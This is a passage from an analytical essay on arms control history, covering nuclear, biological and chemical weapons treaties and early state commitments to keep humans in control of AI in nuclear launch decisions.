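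The list can also omit restraint on catastrophic weapons. When a weapon is so dangerous that neither side would deploy it anyway, as in the Harmony game, states may never sign a treaty. CNAS includes a few cases of tacit restraint, such as the superpowers' decision not to deploy neutron bombs, but restraint that nobody discussed leaves little evidence.

Selection probably also hides much of the effect of verification. In the table, limits that are hard to check do only slightly worse than the rest. But if Coe and Vaynman are right about inspection, rivals who can't check each other safely will often fail to reach a treaty, so the hard-to-check limits in the table are unusual cases. For the same reason, military value could matter even more than it appears to in the table. Egel and Vaynman recommend multilateral treaties where states give up little by complying. If governments already think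 this way, the list will contain few multilateral treaties on weapons that armies badly want.

A better test would list weapons, code each for harm, value and ease of checking, and only then look for agreements. Vaynman and Volpe took a similar approach, starting from 24 technologies, but they sorted them by how well monitoring could work rather than by how much damage they could do. No comparable study appears to have sorted weapons primarily by harm.

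## Case history: nuclear weapons

The nuclear record is a useful test because the danger stayed much the same while the agreements changed. From about 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other as a society. They reached agreements in some years and failed to in others, and the limits on their own arsenals have since all lapsed, so something besides the size of the danger must explain these changes.

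### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons in June 1946, telling the delegates they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. A State Department committee had concluded earlier that year that inspection alone would fail, because the steps toward a reactor and toward a bomb were nearly the same. If the authority alone could run dangerous plants, any national one would be a violation, and nobody would have to judge its purpose.

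The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days after the United States presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, with controls to follow. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while its rival still had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to give up its monopoly without knowing whether the Soviet Union would stop its secret crash programme. The commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

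Both governments also saw inspection as a threat to their secrets, as Coe and Vaynman show. In a 1951 report, the CIA noted that freer inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but bring a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It recommended restricting inspections, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

The Baruch Plan's failure is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem. Officials on both sides understood what the weapon could become, but in mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so a war would not yet have destroyed both countries. For Stalin, the immediate danger was that only the United States had the bomb, and fear gave him a reason to build his own.

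### The hotline and the Partial Test Ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which did not require either side to reveal military secrets or limit its weapons.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to check for underground tests, which could not always be distinguished from earthquakes with the instruments of the time. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would allow no more than three. Leaving out underground tests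 removed the need for inspectors, because tests in the atmosphere release debris that a rival can detect from outside the country.

The signatories also gave up less under the partial ban than they would have under a full one. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had given governments another reason to act, so the treaty was partly a response to a bounded harm, one that no government thought would destroy its country.

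### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. China's first test the following year made the problem more urgent. Both superpowers wanted to stop the weapon from spreading, but the United States was also considering a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to get access to the bomb. Once the United States dropped the idea, the two countries could agree on a text, and they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968.

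The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they pursue negotiations on disarmament. Its other members promise not to acquire the weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The superpowers avoided the transparency–security trade-off because neither had to admit the other's inspectors to its weapons sites. The treaty also preserved their advantage over everyone else. Fear of nuclear war and the wish to protect a monopoly were both reasons to support the treaty, so the NPT can't show which mattered more.

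Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) deserves some of the credit, as do alliances and American pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members' review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022, as Goodman reported in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The treaty remains in force.

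### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose limits on missile defences. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the first limits on the superpowers' main nuclear forces to this letter. Johnson argued mainly that if each country built defences and then more missiles to get through the other's, both would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

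The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union were due to begin in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed two agreements. The first, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

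Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar freeze that the superpowers had discussed without success in 1964. They argue that SALT I succeeded because of satellites. By the time of SALT, each country could watch the other's missile silos from space well enough to do without inspectors. The ABM Treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own forces from them.

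Comparing 1964 with 1972 is useful because the danger was catastrophic in both years, but the balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers. The superpowers could use satellites to check a freeze, and rough equality helps explain why the Soviet Union would want one.

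The limits also left out much of what mattered. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls this one of the most glaring lapses in the record, because the number of deliverable weapons then grew massively. He also notes that missile defences of the time didn't work well, which made them easier to give up. The talks could also be used at home to justify buying weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using them to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more.

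### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated the superpowers' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles based in Europe could reach Moscow or a NATO capital within minutes, which left leaders little time to check a warning before deciding whether to respond.

Satellites were not enough this time because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. Each country needed inspectors to confirm that its rival had destroyed the old missiles and wasn't making new ones. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union refused because inspectors at its missile factories would also learn about weapons that the treaty allowed. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually decided that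 they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous access to only one production plant. A sensor there would detect any banned missile leaving the plant without revealing details of other types. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments considered that risk acceptable. Verification details delayed the treaty even after the two governments had settled the main limits, which supports Coe and Vaynman's view that inspection was the central obstacle.

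Part of the change was political, however. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leadership concluded that the armed forces had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The factories had changed little, but the new leaders took a different view of what they would lose by letting inspectors in. The US had proposed the limit itself in 1981, when the defence official Richard Perle persuaded President Reagan to call for eliminating the missiles entirely. Perkovich presents this as a hawkish administration pursuing arms control partly to win money for new weapons. Gorbachev agreed to the proposal six years later, to general surprise.

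### Do near-disasters produce agreements?

The superpowers signed the hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban less than two months after that. If frightening events regularly lead to agreements, agreements should also have followed other crises and false alarms.

| Event | What followed within about two years |
|---|---|
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests, and the United States soon did the same |
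| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | The hotline and the Partial Test Ban |
| US nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war, 1973 | Further limits on missile defences and underground tests, in talks already under way |
| False alarms in US warning systems, 1979–80 | No new treaty; the Senate never approved SALT II, signed before the alarms |
| Soviet false alarm and the Able Archer exercise, 1983 | The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks; negotiations resumed in 1985 |
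| Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, from 2022 | The United States broke off talks, and Russia suspended its part in New START |

Only the Cuban crisis has a strong claim to have produced an agreement, and even then the main ideas had been proposed earlier. The United States had proposed better communication between leaders in the spring of 1962. In August, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a test ban that exempted underground explosions. Khrushchev refused that ban before the crisis and accepted it afterwards, which is probably the best evidence that the scare mattered. But by July 1963 he had finished a large series of tests and was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. Either could have made him more willing to sign.

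In an article for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger says that the threat of nuclear war did not sink in until the Cuban crisis. He doubts that the false alarms or Able Archer, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack, much affected governments' openness to arms control. One likely reason is that few people knew about them at the time. Reagan did write in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets seemed afraid of attack, and he soon became more conciliatory in public. But the INF Treaty came four years later, under a different Soviet leader.

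Officials can also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis. Weisiger suggests that a serious nuclear crisis in Ukraine might persuade Russian officials that brinkmanship works. Even a hotline can become a bargaining tool, because the more the United States stresses the value of its line to Beijing, the more China can signal its resolve by not answering.

The Cuban missile crisis seems to have hastened agreements that had already been proposed, required few concessions and were easy to verify. It did not bring the superpowers any closer to limiting their arsenals, which kept growing for years.

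### The sceptics and their critics

The strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control must fail between hostile powers, because enemies won't give up weapons they think they need, and states that have become friends hardly need a treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies a similar argument to a century of American policy. She contends that the United States keeps to the letter and even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Her main nuclear example is the Soviet Union, which greatly increased the number and lethality of its warheads in the 1970s and 1980s after signing SALT I and the ABM Treaty. She also points out that the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, despite predictions of a new build-up, still signed an agreement with Russia to cut long-range forces.

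The evidence of cheating is strong. The Soviet Union built a radar that violated the ABM Treaty, and Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which led the United States to withdraw in 2019. The build-up after 1972 is weaker evidence of cheating, because SALT I allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to add warheads to their missiles, and the United States had begun to do so first. The build-up is better evidence that the treaty was poor than that either country broke it.

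Wolfsthal replies that good agreements assume some cheating. Verification can expose a breach early enough for the other side to respond, and in his view it has kept Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations. The Soviet Union eventually corrected its radar violation. The treaties also gave each side regular information about the other's forces, and the INF Treaty gave leaders more time to decide.

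The history is mixed on whether enemies can agree to limits. In May 1972 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and had just mined its main port, yet Leonid Brezhnev received President Nixon in Moscow and signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba. Sceptics can answer that relations were already improving in each case. Perkovich thinks that restraint also helps to improve relations, and that better relations then make further restraint possible.

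The largest reductions fit the sceptics' view better. The two countries had about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads at their peaks and have roughly 4,000 each today. Most of that fall came as the Cold War ended or afterwards, and some of it from cuts each country made without a treaty. Gray's argument goes too far if it means that enemies can't reach useful agreements, but he was right that they seldom make deep cuts while they remain enemies.

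### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the two governments had already used the only extension it allowed.

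Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined and did not try to negotiate a replacement (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). His administration wanted a new kind of agreement that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If it existed, it would have run out in August. That month, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

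On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The last of its four points repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the weapons from spreading (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration sets no timetable and no limits, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

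In one small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that it will negotiate only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts, the Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But a three-way deal would be much harder to balance than the Cold War treaties. Perkovich explains that the United States believes it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, while each of them would see a force of that size as a threat and build more weapons. All three accept that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about what would count as a fair balance.

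### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

| Purpose | First major agreement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent accidents and misunderstandings | Hotline, 1963 | Still in place |
| Keep other countries from getting the weapon | NPT, 1968 | In force, but under strain |
| Limit the superpowers' main forces | SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No such treaty in force |

The Partial Test Ban, which also remains in force, doesn't fit neatly into any row because it both restricted the signatories' own tests and made it harder for newcomers to develop a bomb.

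The superpowers began with the agreements that required them to give up the least, and those have lasted longest. A hotline requires neither side to give up anything, and the NPT mainly restricts countries that have no nuclear weapons. Treaties limiting a country's own forces came last, and each has expired or collapsed. All three kinds of agreement were responses to the danger of nuclear war, so the differences in when they were made and how long they lasted must come mostly from what states had to give up. Promises to keep AI out of launch decisions are similar to the hotline because they are meant to prevent a war that nobody intends.

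The end of New START is therefore serious evidence against the broad version of the claim that the scale of the danger is enough to produce limits. Governments rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack, so fear of nuclear war can lead them to refuse cuts as well as accept them.

A defender of the claim can point out that limits on long-range nuclear forces lasted more than half a century, though they were renewed or replaced several times, whereas the interwar limits on battleships lasted only about fourteen years. Fear of nuclear war may have brought the superpowers back to negotiations after each breakdown, and it may do so again.

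Even at their strictest, these treaties allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, still enough to destroy one another. The limits mainly lowered costs, made the rivals more predictable to each other and gave each side less reason to strike first. Those benefits matter, but they depend on how the two forces compare and how well each side can observe the other's, both of which can change even if the danger of a full nuclear war does not.

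## Case history: biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins to cause disease, while chemical weapons poison people directly. A contagious disease can keep spreading after an attack, perhaps back to the country that released it, but a chemical agent harms only the people exposed to it. The treaty on biological weapons still has much weaker controls than the treaty on chemical weapons, so a larger danger does not always produce a stronger agreement.

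| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Using either kind of weapon in war | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons |
| Declarations | None | Annual reports, which many members don't submit | Compulsory |
| Inspections | None | None | Routine, and at short notice if a member asks |
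| Inspectorate | None | None | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The Geneva Protocol followed the First World War, in which gas killed roughly 90,000 people. States could still make and store the weapons it covered, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol banned only first use. Italy broke it by gassing Ethiopians in 1935–36. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used both chemical and biological weapons in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. In Europe, both sides kept large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War but did not use them in battle, probably because each expected the other to retaliate.

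### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By 1969 the US military had accepted seven biological agents for use, and one plant in Arkansas could produce 650 tons of agent a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). On 25 November that year, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the stockpile. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

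Military planners had doubts about biological weapons. Victims take days to fall ill, so an attack does little to stop an advancing army. The results depend on wind and sunlight, and a contagious agent might spread to the attacker's own troops or allies. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons rather than biological ones.

The third reason was the risk that others would copy the American programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries how to kill cheaply on a large scale. This argument reflected both a fear of catastrophe and a wish to protect the advantage that nuclear weapons gave a few rich states.

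Domestic politics also encouraged Nixon to renounce biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he faced protests over the use of tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons was popular and did not hinder the war effort. He let the army keep using tear gas, with restrictions, and kept a stockpile of lethal chemical weapons for retaliation.

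Davis, a former British defence intelligence officer, objects that Nixon's announcement gave the false impression that the American weapons didn't work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* observes that Nixon ended the programme just as it had succeeded after 25 years of effort. But a weapon can work in trials and still add little to an arsenal that includes thousands of nuclear warheads.

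### A treaty without verification

Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies were less willing to give up. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty, then accepted separate treaties in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to hold biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The test is purpose because a laboratory may need anthrax to make a vaccine. A member that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. An early British draft provided for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks, but the final text left this out.

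Nixon's decision made it easier for the United States to accept a treaty without verification. The country was already destroying its weapons and didn't plan to rebuild them even if the Soviet Union cheated, so inspections would have had little effect on its policy. American officials also thought the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. But Soviet leaders expected to gain more, and without inspections they were unlikely to be caught.

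### The secret Soviet programme

Around the time the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders decided to build a much larger biological weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Their reasons remain partly obscure because the documents are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) points to lobbying by Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and promised new weapons to win support for their field. According to Davis, Soviet officials also didn't believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons.

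If Davis is right, the lack of verification let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States with no convincing way to show that it had ended its own program.

The main organisation, Biopreparat, presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Davis estimates that at its height it ran 52 sites and employed at least 50,000 people, and that another 15,000 worked at military sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. The military planned to use tularemia on the battlefield, anthrax against rear areas, and plague and smallpox against cities. Davis reports that long-range missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985.

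The first public clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. That year a senior British official still described the threat of biological weapons as "nebulous".

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A British and American team visited some of the sites in January 1991. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected the following year. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention.

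Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down over access to military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again said that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Zilinskas warns that Russia may revive the programme, partly because the military institutes remain closed to outsiders and Putin has spoken of developing new weapons based on genetics.

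This history doesn't fit well with the argument from fear or the argument that states give up only weapons of little use. The danger of an epidemic didn't stop the Soviet Union from preparing to spread smallpox. The United States judged that biological weapons had little military value, but the Soviet Union disagreed and didn't consider them redundant, even though it had as many nuclear warheads as the United States. A study of arms control written in 1985 might well have counted the convention as a success, because the largest violation of it was still secret.

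### Why chemical weapons were easier to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members must declare their stocks and weapons factories and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, which the inspectors visit regularly. Any member can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The host can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the suspicion.

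Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it in Russia and the United States. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed.

Inspection suits chemical weapons because armies need them by the ton. The ingredients are also toxic and corrosive, so a factory needs special equipment that inspectors can recognise. By contrast, *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people. The equipment to produce it could fit in a single room, and nearly all of it has civilian uses. A state doesn't need a stockpile, because it can take over a legitimate plant and grow large quantities within days.

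The difference is even greater for a contagious agent, because it multiplies in its victims and a small amount could start an epidemic. The property that could make a biological weapon catastrophic therefore also makes it easy to hide. When more dangerous weapons are easier to hide, states may have more reason to want an agreement but less ability to check that others are complying.

Chemical weapons had also lost much of their appeal to the superpowers. In 1985, eight years before the treaty, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile. American chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspections and supported the result, so the worry about commercial secrets was manageable.

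### Violations of the chemical ban

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were linked to the old programme, far more than Assad had declared.

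Russia finished destroying its declared stocks of chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, a former Russian spy in England fell gravely ill from Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the poisoning and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

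Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared, but they may miss what it keeps back. Members also never requested a challenge inspection, their strongest tool, in the treaty's first 25 years. Even so, Syria gave up most of its best weapons, and its later attacks relied heavily on chlorine, an industrial chemical much less deadly than sarin. The inspections didn't stop a determined violator, but they seem to have reduced the harm it could do.

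### The collapse of the biological protocol

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq led members of the biological convention to start negotiating a protocol, or additional treaty, in 1995. The draft of March 2001 would have required members to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters wanted to make any government considering cheating less confident of escaping detection, though they didn't expect inspectors to find every secret laboratory.

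On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could save it. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, and that the list changed often. Inspectors could visit only a small sample. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

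The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and the most extensive biological defence programme of any country in the talks. A visitor might work out a company's production methods from the layout of its equipment, or its expected sales from the size of its plant. Inspectors at a defence laboratory might learn which diseases the country was poorly prepared for. In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that US agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research. Inspections could have exposed such work and raised doubts about whether it was legal.

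This looks like Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, but Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible wouldn't have given useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, the talks would have failed even without any secrets to protect.

That standard may be too strict. Inspectors would probably miss a single hidden room, but a programme with 52 sites and tens of thousands of staff is much harder to hide. Even occasional visits to Biopreparat might have shown that its plants did very little civilian work. The protocol might therefore have been useful against a large state programme, even if it did almost nothing to stop a small one.

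An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger (*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*) that the United States was the only country that didn't support the protocol at that session. Secretary of State Colin Powell suggested that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the draft too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" it.

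Ward, who was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway because every country had a veto. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of dangerous agents, which would have shielded small weapons programmes. It also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme, and to prevent investigations of suspicious outbreaks like the one in Sverdlovsk. Iran, China and others demanded an end to export controls on biological equipment. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

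Ward had an interest in defending his own side, but these demands appear in the negotiating papers, and several countries had rejected the draft as a basis for agreement two months before Mahley spoke. The American decision ended the talks. Without it, the remaining members might have produced a protocol, but probably a weaker one than the United States turned down.

### Stigma or lack of use?

No government today admits to having biological weapons, and 189 countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. One explanation is that most people find the deliberate spread of disease abhorrent. Another is that states had little use for the weapons in the first place.

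Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, favours the second explanation. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He goes too far in suggesting that only a few terrorists or cult members have ever used them, since Japan spread plague in China. But no state is confirmed to have carried out a biological attack on that scale since 1945.

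The Geneva Protocol condemned chemical and biological weapons together, but states have been more willing to use chemical ones. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it in its civil war. Stigma should have restrained the use of both kinds about equally. Chemical weapons work within minutes and stay roughly where an army puts them, which suggests that usefulness explains more of the difference than stigma does.

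Iraq's behaviour in 1991 points to fear of retaliation as a further cause. According to Davis, Iraq had prepared 25 missiles with biological warheads by the end of 1990. It didn't fire them during the Gulf War, in which three of its enemies had nuclear weapons, and it didn't use its chemical weapons against them either.

Stigma better explains why violators hide what they are doing. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that his country was fully prepared to use poison gas and germ warfare if its enemies did so first. Zilinskas recounts that Soviet leaders considered this a serious indiscretion because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. Half a century later the Soviet Union was still hiding a vast programme, while it paraded its nuclear missiles through Moscow. Secrecy also kept rivals from responding, so shame was not necessarily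 the only motive. But secrecy made the weapons less useful as a deterrent, because a state can't openly threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having.

The stigma therefore seems to have limited what states could do with biological weapons more than it stopped them from building the weapons. The practical restraint may also be less secure than it looks, because it depends partly on the risk that an epidemic could also harm the state that started it. A state with a secret vaccine for its own population would have less to fear from releasing a disease.

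### The current talks and Trump's AI proposal

A working group set up in 2022 is trying again to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. It was due to finish in December 2025 but couldn't agree on a report. A meeting of all member states that month lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. The group's draft included a proposal for further talks on verification that could lead to legally binding measures.

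The group met again in August 2026. Members made progress on a body to review scientific developments but still disagreed over export controls, as they had in 2001, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five days of negotiation left before the group had to report to a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that, as the final session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world might never recover". He noted that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

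The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, but on 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to spend less time analysing the details of the proposal and more time using the political opening.

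The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva, where he suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks earlier and trace their source. He said it could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, to keep dangerous material from people who might use it as a weapon. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it. The Trench concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind.

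Most of the uses DiNanno listed would help governments carry out the convention at home or respond to an attack. The closest to verification would be a system that compared a country's reports with its scientific publications, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flagged discrepancies. It might detect a plant with far more fermentation capacity than its products required, or a group of microbiologists who had suddenly stopped publishing. Biopreparat probably left traces of both kinds, but a small laboratory might not leave any.

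Such a system also couldn't determine why a laboratory was growing a dangerous organism, which the convention's test of purpose requires. Someone would still have to visit the site, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. A system that relied on public information would raise less worry about exposing secrets, but it would reveal more about open societies than closed ones. Mahley criticized the inspections in 2001 for much the same fault.

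## What states have agreed about catastrophic AI risks

There is no treaty that limits AI to prevent catastrophic harm. Since 2022, governments have made weaker commitments, most of them about keeping people in charge of decisions that could start or widen a war. Some have also signed joint statements on the dangers of frontier AI. None of these commitments is legally binding, so how well they support the claim that states agree to limits in catastrophic domains depends on what governments would have to give up to keep them.

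### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint commitment in July 2022, in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They wanted Russia and China to match the promise, which as allies they hardly needed from one another. Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Russia and China to do so in May 2024.

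The word "informing" makes this promise stricter than the later ones. A president deciding whether to launch depends on satellites, radar and analysts. If a warning of an attack came from software alone and nobody checked it, the three governments would have broken their promise even if a person gave the final order. But they didn't define "critical", so each government can decide which parts of its system the promise covers.

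The commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is narrower because it covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both countries can still use AI in early warning, and neither had to tell the other anything about its command system. In the same readout, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which doesn't rule out any specific use. Russia has joined neither commitment, although its promise might matter most because of its Perimeter system.

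### The vote at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to forces. More than 110 states voted in favour and dozens abstained. The United States and Russia voted against.

If fear of catastrophe makes states more willing to accept limits, this resolution should have been easy to support. The United States had already promised human control twice, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The American and Russian votes are therefore evidence against the claim, though how strong that evidence is depends on why the two states voted as they did.

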